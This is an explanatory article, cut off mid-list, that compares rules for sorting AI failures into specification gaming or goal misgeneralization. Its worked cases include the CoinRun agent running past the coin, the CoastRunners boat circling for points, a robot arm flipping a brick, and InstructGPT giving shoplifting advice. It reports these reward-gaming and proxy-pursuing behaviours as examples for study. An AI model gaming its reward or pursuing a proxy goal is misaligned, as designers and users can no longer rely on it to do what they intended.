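# Borderline cases between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

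## How do specification gaming and goal misgeneralization differ?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two kinds of failure in which an AI system skilfully does something its designers did not want. In specification gaming, the designers set a flawed objective, and the system scores well by exploiting the flaw. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback during training was correct, but the system learned an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one until circumstances changed. Both terms come from AI safety research, mostly on reinforcement learning.

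### How a reward shapes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action. A reward function scores what happens as a number, and after each batch of attempts the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high numbers more likely. The designers choose the reward function and the training situations, but they don't write the policy themselves.

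The training algorithm only has scores for situations that occurred, which leaves the network's behavior in other situations ambiguous. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but act differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting point, and on the method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

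Their toy example uses no neural network. Alice teaches a booking assistant by letting it watch her choose flights. One list offers a non-stop night flight at a price of 7, a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. She takes the non-stop. Her real preferences amount to a penalty of 1 per unit of price, 5 per stop and 3 for flying at night, so the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. An assistant with the same penalty for stops but a *bonus* of 1 per unit of price and 2 for flying at night would score them 9, 1 and 3, and so predict the same choice. The second list in the example doesn't distinguish the two sets of weights either. The assistant's observations of Alice were all accurate, but it may still book her the most expensive non-stop night flight available.

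The wrong set of weights is a proxy, something that correlated with the right answer in training but can stop doing so later. This happens because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those afterwards. For Alice's assistant, a list with two non-stop flights would be enough. An agent can also cause the shift itself. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, and then let it run for 200. The agent destroyed the monsters, but it had hardly encountered a monster-free world before, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

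To say where such a failure sits, Shah and colleagues borrow a list of three objectives from a 2018 article by Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team:

- The *intended objective* is what the designers have in mind, whether or not they managed to write it down. (The original term is "ideal objective", glossed as "wishes".)
- The *training reward* is what they actually used to build the system (the "design objective", or "blueprint").
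- The *behavioural objective* is the goal that best describes what the finished system does (the "revealed objective").

A gap between the intended objective and the training reward leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the training reward and the behavioural objective leads to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also call these "outer" and "inner" misalignment, terms that other researchers define differently. The behavioural objective describes how the system behaves, and the definition does not require the network to represent a goal or have desires. It is the hardest of the three to identify, because several goals may describe the same behaviour and the best description may change with the environment.

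### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their first detailed example, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to the article, they rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which also raises its bottom face and is much easier than stacking because it takes less fine control.

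*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), the original report of the experiment, mentions the flip only in passing but explains how such a reward comes about. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements practically never produce one. Popov and colleagues therefore added partial rewards: 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they reasoned that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. While they were still designing these rewards, one version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, so the arm could earn it by flipping the brick. (This differs a little from the later account, though the flaw is the same in both.) In another case, the arm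 would not stack at all, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other standard case, an agent that learned to play the boat racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

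Krakovna and colleagues class the boat as a case of bad reward shaping, in which rewards for intermediate steps change which policy is best. Shaping rewards don't change the best policy if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they reward the *change* in some measure of progress. Under such a scheme, a trip in a circle back to the same state earns no reward overall, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave the boat reward on every lap.

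The arm and the boat found their loopholes in training, without any change in circumstances, and were rewarded for using them, so more training on the same reward would, if anything, have made them better at it. The learning algorithm was not at fault. As Krakovna and colleagues concede, the circling boat is a success for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high scores. The flipped brick is a failure only because the designers wanted something else. Krakovna and colleagues put it on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it win, and they say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

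### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, known for an agent that runs past the coin in the video game CoinRun, start from a policy that has learned to earn a reward R and then moves to an environment that differs from training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if it now earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward" R′. (A trap for the reader: they call R, the training reward, the "intended objective". In their set-up the designers' wishes and the reward coincide by assumption.)

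They make "act capably" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. On one explanation τ is the work of an agent in pursuit of some reward function. Its probability is an average over the candidates, each weighted by a prior η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

The other explanation is that τ comes from a "device", a fixed rule that maps situations to actions without optimizing anything, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). Langosco and colleagues admit that this definition is hard to use outside toy worlds, since a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the sums quickly become intractable.

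Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learning system, not only those trained with reinforcement learning. It also adds the condition that, in the new situation, the system must still be *capable* of achieving the intended goal even though it pursues a different one. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little further tuning would make it achieve the intended goal.

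Their main case is an agent that the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, had originally built at DeepMind to study how agents learn from one another. The agent moves through a hilly 3D world with coloured spheres, which it must visit in a certain order. The order is random for each task, and the agent has no direct access to it. Entering the right sphere earns +1 and entering a wrong one earns −1. Guessing is a poor strategy because the chance of picking a correct order among n spheres is 2/(n−1)!, which for five spheres is 1 in 12 (the 2 is there because the reversed order also counts). But the training worlds contained an expert bot with the correct order built in. The agent learned to follow the bot, and to keep to the route after the bot had vanished. It copied so faithfully that, in 1,000 trials, every complete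 correct circuit it made ran in the direction the expert had shown.

Shah and colleagues then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before but repeatedly losing points at the spheres. Over 100 runs, it did far worse than a policy that acts at random. Its observations included its past reward, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. The original team had already seen similar behavior with a bot that walked a correct route for 900 steps and then an incorrect one. The agent kept following the bot after the route changed.

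The expert partner was always right during training, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "do as the partner does" earned the same reward. Nobody designed the setup to produce this failure, which makes it better evidence than most examples that such failures happen in practice. Many of the paper's other examples were constructed deliberately and, as Shah and colleagues say, provide little evidence about how common the problem is.

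The same agent can also fail without goal misgeneralization. When Shah and colleagues turned its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. As in goal misgeneralization, the agent failed at its task in a situation that training had not contained, but this was a capability failure because no goal describes what it did. Such failures do less damage in this game. An agent that stands still or wanders about usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert got a large negative reward. Langosco and colleagues found that their two-explanations test distinguishes the two kinds of failure correctly, at least in a small grid world. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one path and behaved randomly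 off it.

### Two rules for sorting failures

Each of the two 2022 papers contains a short rule for telling goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, and the rules are not the same.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores high if the reward is misspecified, and low if the goal has misgeneralized, because the system is then pursuing something else. We can call this the *objective-based rule*.

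Shah and colleagues instead use the *generalization-based rule*, which depends on the history of training. In specification gaming, the feedback was incorrect because the behaviour it favoured most was undesirable. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback given was correct but underspecified, meaning that more than one goal fitted it.

On the cases above the two rules give the same answers:

| Case | Score of the bad behaviour on the training reward | Feedback during training | Label under both rules |
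|---|---|---|---|
| Arm flips the brick | High | Incorrect: flipping earned reward | Specification gaming |
| Boat circles in the lagoon | High, above human players | Incorrect: circling earned reward | Specification gaming |
| Agent follows the anti-expert | Low, below a random policy | Correct, but copying the partner fitted it too | Goal misgeneralization |

The two middle columns alone would put the agent with upside-down observations in the bottom row, because its score was low and its feedback had been correct. So the rules are useful only after the behaviour has been shown to be competent.

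Telling the two apart can also require facts that are hard to get. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that learned from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If it had seen few harmful questions in training, "give an informative answer" may have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did, and this would be goal misgeneralization. But its developers had told the human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. One of the developers guessed, when asked, that raters had sometimes preferred such answers and sometimes not, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

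The two rules can disagree even when all the facts are known, because the objective-based rule depends on the bad behaviour itself and the generalization-based rule depends on the training that came before it. Suppose a reward function is wrong only in situations that training never reached. The finished policy gets into one of them and behaves badly, and the training reward would score that behaviour highly if someone applied it there. This is specification gaming under the objective-based rule but goal misgeneralization under the generalization-based rule, since all the feedback the policy received was correct. Such rewards are plausible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on exactly the situations that separate the true goal from a proxy, which requires assuming a reliable reward there, and concedes that in practice the reward may be misspecified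 in such corner cases. The classification also depends on what counts as part of the "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment. On that reading, the decision to train the sphere-visiting agent only with reliable partners was itself a flaw in the specification, so even the cleanest case of misgeneralization is open to argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal *misspecification* "often" to under-specification, which Shah and colleagues treat as the mark of goal misgeneralization, and adds that a single system can suffer from both failures.

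## Which label fits the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin?

The CoinRun agent is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, and it gets that label under both sorting rules. The usual summary is that the agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Follow-up experiments show that this summary is roughly true but incomplete, and there is also an argument for blaming the specification.

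### The game and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin earns a reward, which is 10 in the version that Shah and colleagues used.

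A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as it needs. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000. Given enough levels, an agent has to learn to jump and dodge in general. But the coin was at the right end of every training level, so an agent could not learn from any number of them whether the goal was to reach the coin or the right end.

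Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. (Their paper is the first version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, from before the team adopted the term "goal misgeneralization".) The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the agent's input images, and they class the result as a capability failure.

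The team did not have to rig the training to get this result, because the right end is the coin's normal place in the game. (In one of their maze experiments, they did have to rig it.) They also tried an agent that another group had trained and published for a study of how such networks see. As jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, report, that agent behaved just like theirs. (The post is the team's own account of the experiments, and jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name.)

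Koch and colleagues trained further agents in games that put the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. The more often this happened, the less often the agent ran past the coin to the end. One reader of the post estimated from its chart that even 2 percent reduced these failures to about a third. The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. The reader guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not enough, but had not yet learned to do anything harder, and did not know how to test this.

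Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each. Their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. They then trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and these agents handled coins placed anywhere in the level. This is more surprising than the 2 percent result, because the agents had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level during training.

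All these experiments changed only the levels and kept the same reward function, so that reward function could train the network to go for the coin. On the ordinary levels, both goals fitted perfectly, so inductive biases determined which one the agent learned. Koch and colleagues suspect that it learned to go right because moving as far right as it can is simple in terms of actions. Other biases concern what a goal looks like. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour, and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did.

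### Two proxies in one network

"Go right", "reach the end of the level" and "touch the wall at the end" all describe the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels. The team could tell these descriptions apart partly because they had trained the agent with an actor-critic method, in which one network has two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which picks the next action. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates guide the actor's training, but the agent does not use them to choose its actions, so its actions may not be the ones that the critic's estimates favour.

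For the 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A critic that had learned what earns reward should have given a lower estimate at the end of a level when there was no coin there.

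The other group's agent had seemed different, because its critic appeared to value the coin on ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco applied that group's tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. One internal feature had seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels, but on the changed levels several features responded to coins and also to saws or coloured ground. They concluded that the network's detection of coins depended on context. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the original study, commented that the agent had been trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the team had realized. Still, he had "no doubt" that getting to the end of the level was the best description of what the agent was trying to do.

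The wall experiment tests whether the actor pursues what the critic rates highest. Koch and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally have been. An actor pursuing the critic's highest rating should therefore stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

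So the critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. In training, the wall was solid and always next to the coin, so an agent that moved right always ended up at both, and the difference never showed. The team describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

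This corrects the 2021 version of the paper, which gave the agent's goal as reaching the far right end of the level. That description works only if the level has an end that stops the agent. The correction also shows how much a behavioural objective depends on which situations people think to test. The label stays the same because the designers wanted neither "move right" nor "get to the wall", and both fitted the feedback.

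### Does the agent ignore the coin altogether?

If the coin doesn't affect where the agent goes, the agent should pick it up as often as it would by accident. That rate is hard to estimate, and the three attempts to do so gave slightly different results.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared the trained agent with a policy that could not see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and ran their own agent again. It earned nearly the same reward as before, and they concluded that it hit moved coins only by chance. Both results may be correct because Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, which the original agent lacked.

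In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the original recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for their baseline. They suggest the 3.63-point difference may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins.

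The baseline is a script that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, not a trained agent with the coin hidden from it. The script's moves don't depend on the coin or the monsters. The 3.63-point gap therefore combines the effect of any tendency to seek the coin with that of everything else the agent learned in 200 million steps, and the comparison can't separate them. (A skilled agent might also jump over coins that a clumsy one would run into, in which case the effect of seeking the coin could be larger than the gap.) Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs a lot from the one in the original paper, and one of its authors confirmed to them that the baselines were different.

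Their better evidence comes from watching the agent, which in one level jumps up and down against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent that even modestly preferred coins to standing at a wall would turn round. However, Armstrong works for the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes the company's proprietary method as a cure for this failure, so the authors had some interest in an ordinary agent failing clearly.

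My reading of this would be that the coin has a small influence on some trained agents and none on others.

 

Either way, the influence is too weak to change what the agent does when the coin and the right end are in different directions. Goals can also generalize partly. In the game with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues placed the agent's goal between the intended one and the fully misgeneralized one, but still counted it as goal misgeneralization.

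### The case for misgeneralization

The agent seems competent enough for either sorting rule to apply, even though "move right" is a very simple goal. It times jumps and avoids monsters in levels it has never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves can't do reliably. A script that does little but move right gets the coin almost as often as the agent does, but the number of coins is a poor measure of the agent's skill because getting coins isn't its goal.

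Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could achieve the intended goal with a little further tuning. The study by Armstrong and colleagues provides some evidence that the CoinRun agent meets this requirement. After training on ordinary levels, their agent trained for only 100,000 more steps on levels with moved coins, using a reward for coins that it had estimated itself. It then got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels and went back for a coin in the same situation where the ordinary agent had stayed at the wall.

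An agent that runs past the coin and stops at the wall gets 0 from the training reward, so the objective-based rule labels this goal misgeneralization. The generalization-based rule gives the same label because the training feedback was correct but fitted more than one goal. The agent received a reward whenever it took the coin and at no other time, as the designers intended.

Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a further test, the *root-cause rule*, which classifies a failure by whether incorrect rewards in training or inductive biases mainly caused it. CoinRun had no incorrect rewards, so under this rule the main cause was inductive biases.

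The rules agree because the reward function is a program. Anyone can work out what reward it would give in a level that training never included, and nobody disputes the result. That reward is also correct wherever the coin is, so the function has no hidden flaw outside the training levels that would make the objective-based and generalization-based rules disagree.

Rohin Shah makes the point about programs in *Pop quiz* (2023), an essay that argues against sorting failures this way at all. He still calls CoinRun "clearly" an instance of goal misgeneralization. He finds cases difficult when people give the reward, for example when programmers approve or reject an AI system's code. One then has to decide what those people "would have" approved in a situation that never came up, and different answers give different labels.

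### The case for a specification failure

The argument on the other side is that the agent never had access to the reward program, only to the rewards that the program gave on the training levels, and those rewards did not favour the coin over the right end. Even the designers' description combines the two. Cobbe and colleagues say the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when training gave it no way to tell, but they answer that this is exactly what makes the problem hard.

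If the training levels are part of the specification, the specification was incomplete, and the designers could have completed it. In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues present a harder variant of the game in which coins are scattered over platforms and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. An agent that only ran right would miss coins and lose reward. John Wentworth defends a general version of this view in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He claims that if training succeeds at optimizing what it was set up to optimize, any failure to carry over to new situations is an "outer" failure, roughly meaning that the designers set up the wrong thing. On that view, the CoinRun agent is a case of specification gaming, like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

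The method that Armstrong and colleagues promote shows how little information was missing from the original training. Their agent collected images, but no rewards, from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and compared them with what it had seen in training. It arrived at two candidate reward functions, reaching the right end and getting the coin, but had no basis for choosing between them. A version that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. Another version got it in 71.70 percent after a human looked at one picture typical of each candidate and picked the correct one, which supplied the single missing bit of information. Since the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how much it contributed to narrowing the possibilities to these two candidates.

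This argument is right about the cause of the failure, but it only changes the label if "specification" covers the choice of levels as well as the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the narrower sense and calls the CoinRun goal correctly specified, because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The narrower sense also preserves a difference between CoinRun and the boat race. The boat race's reward function rewarded going in circles and would have kept doing so on any number of similar courses, whereas CoinRun's gave no reward for running past the coin and needed no correction once the coins moved. That difference is a good reason to keep calling the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, even though better training levels would have prevented it.

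## Is a reward wrong if it leaves the deciding situations out?

The sorting rules give CoinRun the same label, but they can give different labels when a reward function is wrong only about situations that never came up in training. A made-up example illustrates this.

### Two designers and one agent

Suppose Ana and Ben each want an agent that finds the way out of a maze. They train their agents in the same mazes, where the exit door is the only red thing. Ana's reward function gives 10 points for touching an exit door. Ben's gives 10 points for touching anything red, because colour is easy for a program to detect.

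Say the agent makes a million attempts in training and reaches the door in 950,000 of them. Ana's function gives 10 points for each of these and 0 for the rest, and so does Ben's. The learning algorithm gets nothing but these numbers. If both designers start from the same network and the same random seed, it makes the same adjustments for both, and they end up with identical agents. (With different seeds the agents could differ, but only by chance.)

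Ana and Ben then try their agents in 1,000 mazes with grey exit doors and a red lamp in a dead end. The agent walks straight to the lamp in 900 of these mazes, takes the exit in 40, and gets lost in 60.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function gives 10 points for | Touching an exit door | Touching anything red |
| Average reward per training attempt | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average reward per new maze | 0.4 | 9.0 |
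| Objective-based rule | Goal misgeneralization | Specification gaming |
| Generalization-based rule | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Root-cause rule | Inductive biases | Inductive biases |

The objective-based rule gives different labels to the same network doing the same thing. The label depends on the reward function, so nobody could tell which label applies by studying only the agent.

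### Can a reward that training never gave explain anything?

A reward can shape an agent only if the learning algorithm receives it. Ben's function would have given 10 points for the lamp, but there were no lamps in training, so that part of the function had no effect. If he had corrected it before training, he would still have got the same agent. One can therefore object that the objective-based rule sorts failures by what the designer wrote rather than by what caused them. This objection doesn't apply to the other two rules, because they depend only on the rewards given in training.

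The best reply is that the text of the reward function still matters after the agent has failed. If Ana lets her agent keep learning in the new mazes, it will get nothing for lamps and 10 points for exits, so training will push it towards the exits. Ben's function would reward the walk to the lamp in nine mazes out of ten and strengthen the habit. The text also matters for monitoring. If both designers log the average reward after release, Ana will see it fall from 9.5 to 0.4 and know that something is badly wrong, but Ben will see it fall only to 9.0 and may think the mazes are just slightly harder. Shah and colleagues recommend making sure the scoring function is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization, and then monitoring the system in use. They add that a team that detects the problem still has to work out how to retrain the system.

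These differences matter to anyone repairing the agent, but they are facts about the reward function and would hold even if the agent had not failed. Suppose training had happened to produce an agent that looks for exits, as Ben wanted. The reward in his log would collapse in the new mazes, which would be a false alarm, and further training there could turn the agent into one that looks for lamps. The mistake in his function is just as dangerous in this case, although there is no failure to classify. So the reply gives a good reason to check what a reward function gives in new situations, but a weak one for classifying failures by the result.

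It does somewhat better on responsibility. Unlike Ana, Ben wrote down something he didn't mean, but his slip made no difference to the agent. Training only on red doors did make a difference, and they both did that. However, if they had used doors of several colours, Ana would probably have got a good agent, whereas Ben would also have had to rewrite his function to get one.

### The lava gridworld

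The objection depends on the finished agent no longer using the reward function. This is true of an ordinary trained policy, which doesn't calculate rewards, but not of an agent that plans by using the reward function to compare possible routes and take the best.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied a planning robot of this kind. The robot crosses a grid to a target, and its designer expects only dirt and grass on the way. In the paper's more realistic version, the designer intends a value of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot isn't told each cell's terrain type, but receives 50 numbers that vary with the terrain. One way to turn the designer's values into a reward function is to collect 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass cells and fit a linear formula that predicts the value from the numbers. The training map is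 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. On the test map, 5 percent of the cells are lava, and the formula gives lava an arbitrary value because the examples included none. A robot that simply maximizes the formula's value is likely to drive into the lava.

As with Ben's lamp, the reward for lava played no part on the training map. But this robot calculates it on the test map and chooses its route accordingly, so the mistake in the reward function causes the failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward "misspecified", and it also counts as misspecified under the objective-based rule whenever the arbitrary value happens to be high. Under the generalization-based rule, the failure must count as misgeneralization, because the rewards on the training map were fine. That makes some sense in this version, since the formula was learned from correct examples and generalized badly to lava.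 Whether the failure is one of reward or generalization depends on whether we are describing the planner, which used a wrong reward, or the formula that produced it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a version with two sensors that always agree about the terrain in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. If the designer relied on the second sensor, the robot heads for the lava. This is the red-door problem with sensors instead of colours, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "reward hacking" and compare it to the boat race. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the boat found its loophole during training.

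In the replies to *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, one commenter uses the lava map to test definitions. In the example, a reward function gives +100 for lava, and the trained policy walks through lava whenever it can. If we judge the reward function only on the lava-free training map, it has no fault. If we then judge the policy by that reward function, the policy has no fault either, since it does what the function favours, even though something has clearly gone wrong. To avoid this, we have to judge the reward function on lava too, or judge the policy by what the designers wanted. The commenter prefers to judge the policy's behaviour in use directly, which fits the objection better because it doesn't rely on rewards that nobody gave.

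The remedy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose is to treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose functions that lead to good behaviour on the training map. If w* stands for the true weights on each kind of terrain, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a route the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, φ(ξ) counts the terrain along that route, E is the average over such routes, and β measures how good the designer is at this job. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the count for lava is always zero and the true weight for lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing from what the designer wrote about lava. It considers a range of reward functions that fit equally well and plans for the worst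 of them.

In the experiments, this robot avoided lava better than one that took the reward literally. But it also avoids *good* surprises, such as a pot of gold it has never seen before. The method also requires a lot of knowledge about how the reward was chosen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the method knows which reward functions the designer could have chosen from and how an agent would behave under each.

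This method accepts the objection in full, because it treats two reward functions as the same evidence if they lead to the same behaviour in training. That seems right for a lava value the designer never thought about, and for Ben, who chose colour because it was convenient. But it seems wrong for Ana, because somebody who writes "exit" probably means the exit, even if every exit so far has been red.

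### When the agent causes the shift

The experimenters introduced the new terrain on the lava map, but in two small games by Shah and colleagues, the agents created the new situation themselves.

In the game with apples and shields, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. An apple earns +1, and meeting a monster without a shield earns -1. Shields earn nothing by themselves. The agent ate some apples in training and got rewards for them, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, its training included information that distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. But the episodes had too little time without monsters for the wrong goal to reduce the reward much. Leaving out the deciding situations can therefore be a matter of degree.

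The reward function itself was fine. Agents trained on 100-step episodes with the same function behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random. Under all three rules, this case is goal misgeneralization. One could still blame the designers for choosing short episodes, but that repeats the CoinRun argument about what belongs to the "specification".

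The other game is harder to classify. An agent earns +1 for every tree it fells on a 10 by 10 grid with room for ten trees. The chance that a new tree appears depends on the number n still standing:

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance of a new tree growing is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. Over a long run, an agent earns most by leaving enough trees to keep the forest growing. The agent learns continuously while it acts, with no separate episodes.

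At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at cutting down trees always increased its reward. The goals "fell trees sustainably" and "fell trees as fast as possible" both fitted this experience. The agent then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the game, and for a long time it earned almost nothing.

The agent immediately gets +1 for felling the last tree, the same as for any other tree, but then gets almost no further reward. Under the objective-based rule, this is specification gaming if we score the single action and goal misgeneralization if we score the whole run. Scoring the whole run is better because the agent's task was to collect as much reward as possible over time, but the rule as stated doesn't specify which to score. The generalization-based rule also requires a choice, because training has no clear end. Shah and colleagues treat everything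 the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training and what comes next as the test. On that reading, the feedback had been correct and the agent misgeneralized.

The agent's later behavior supports their label. Without any change to the reward function, the agent stopped going for trees when only a few remained, and the forest recovered. By the end, it left the trees alone until at least seven were standing. A misspecified reward would not have corrected it like this. The game is therefore good evidence that a correct reward function matters for retraining, but such a function can't repair an agent that has destroyed the situations it would need to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down all the trees, and they never grew back.

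### InstructGPT's shoplifting answer

Ana and Ben could check what reward their functions would give for a lamp. That isn't possible with InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI chat model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, because its reward came from people's judgements rather than a program.

Fine-tuning does seem to have caused the behaviour. Shah and colleagues show that GPT-3, the model without this fine-tuning, followed the same question with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave a long, well-organized answer. We can infer from this that the feedback favoured informative answers in general, but not what it favoured for questions about crime.

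Under the generalization-based rule, the label depends on which answers the human raters preferred when such questions came up in training. OpenAI's records could in principle show this. Suppose they contained 100 comparisons between criminal advice and a polite refusal. If raters preferred the advice in 90 of them, the feedback was bad and this was specification gaming, but if they preferred it in only 10, the feedback was mostly good and misgeneralization is the better label. Shah and colleagues report that one of the developers guessed the raters were inconsistent, which suggests something in between. The rule has no threshold for how much bad feedback makes a case specification gaming, so even complete records might not settle the label.

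If there were no such comparisons, all the feedback the model received could still have been correct, and the case would count as misgeneralization under the generalization-based rule. Applying the objective-based rule would require knowing what the raters *would have* preferred, which depends on which raters one imagines and what instructions they were given. They might have chosen the advice under the original instruction to put helpfulness first, but would probably have chosen the refusal if told to put safety first. Whichever they would have chosen, nobody actually made that judgement, so it can't have influenced the model, as with Ben's lamp.

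OpenAI could have asked the raters afterwards to compare the shoplifting answer with a refusal under the original instructions. This would have shown whether more feedback of the same kind was likely to fix the problem, but not why the model gave the answer.

### The formal version

In all these cases, the training data fit more than one reward function. For the booking assistant that learns from Alice's choice of flights, Shah and colleagues write out exactly which ones fit. Let c, s and n be the assistant's weights for the price, the number of stops and flying at night. Her choices from the two lists reduce to three conditions:

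- s ≤ 3c
- s ≤ n − c
- s ≤ n + c

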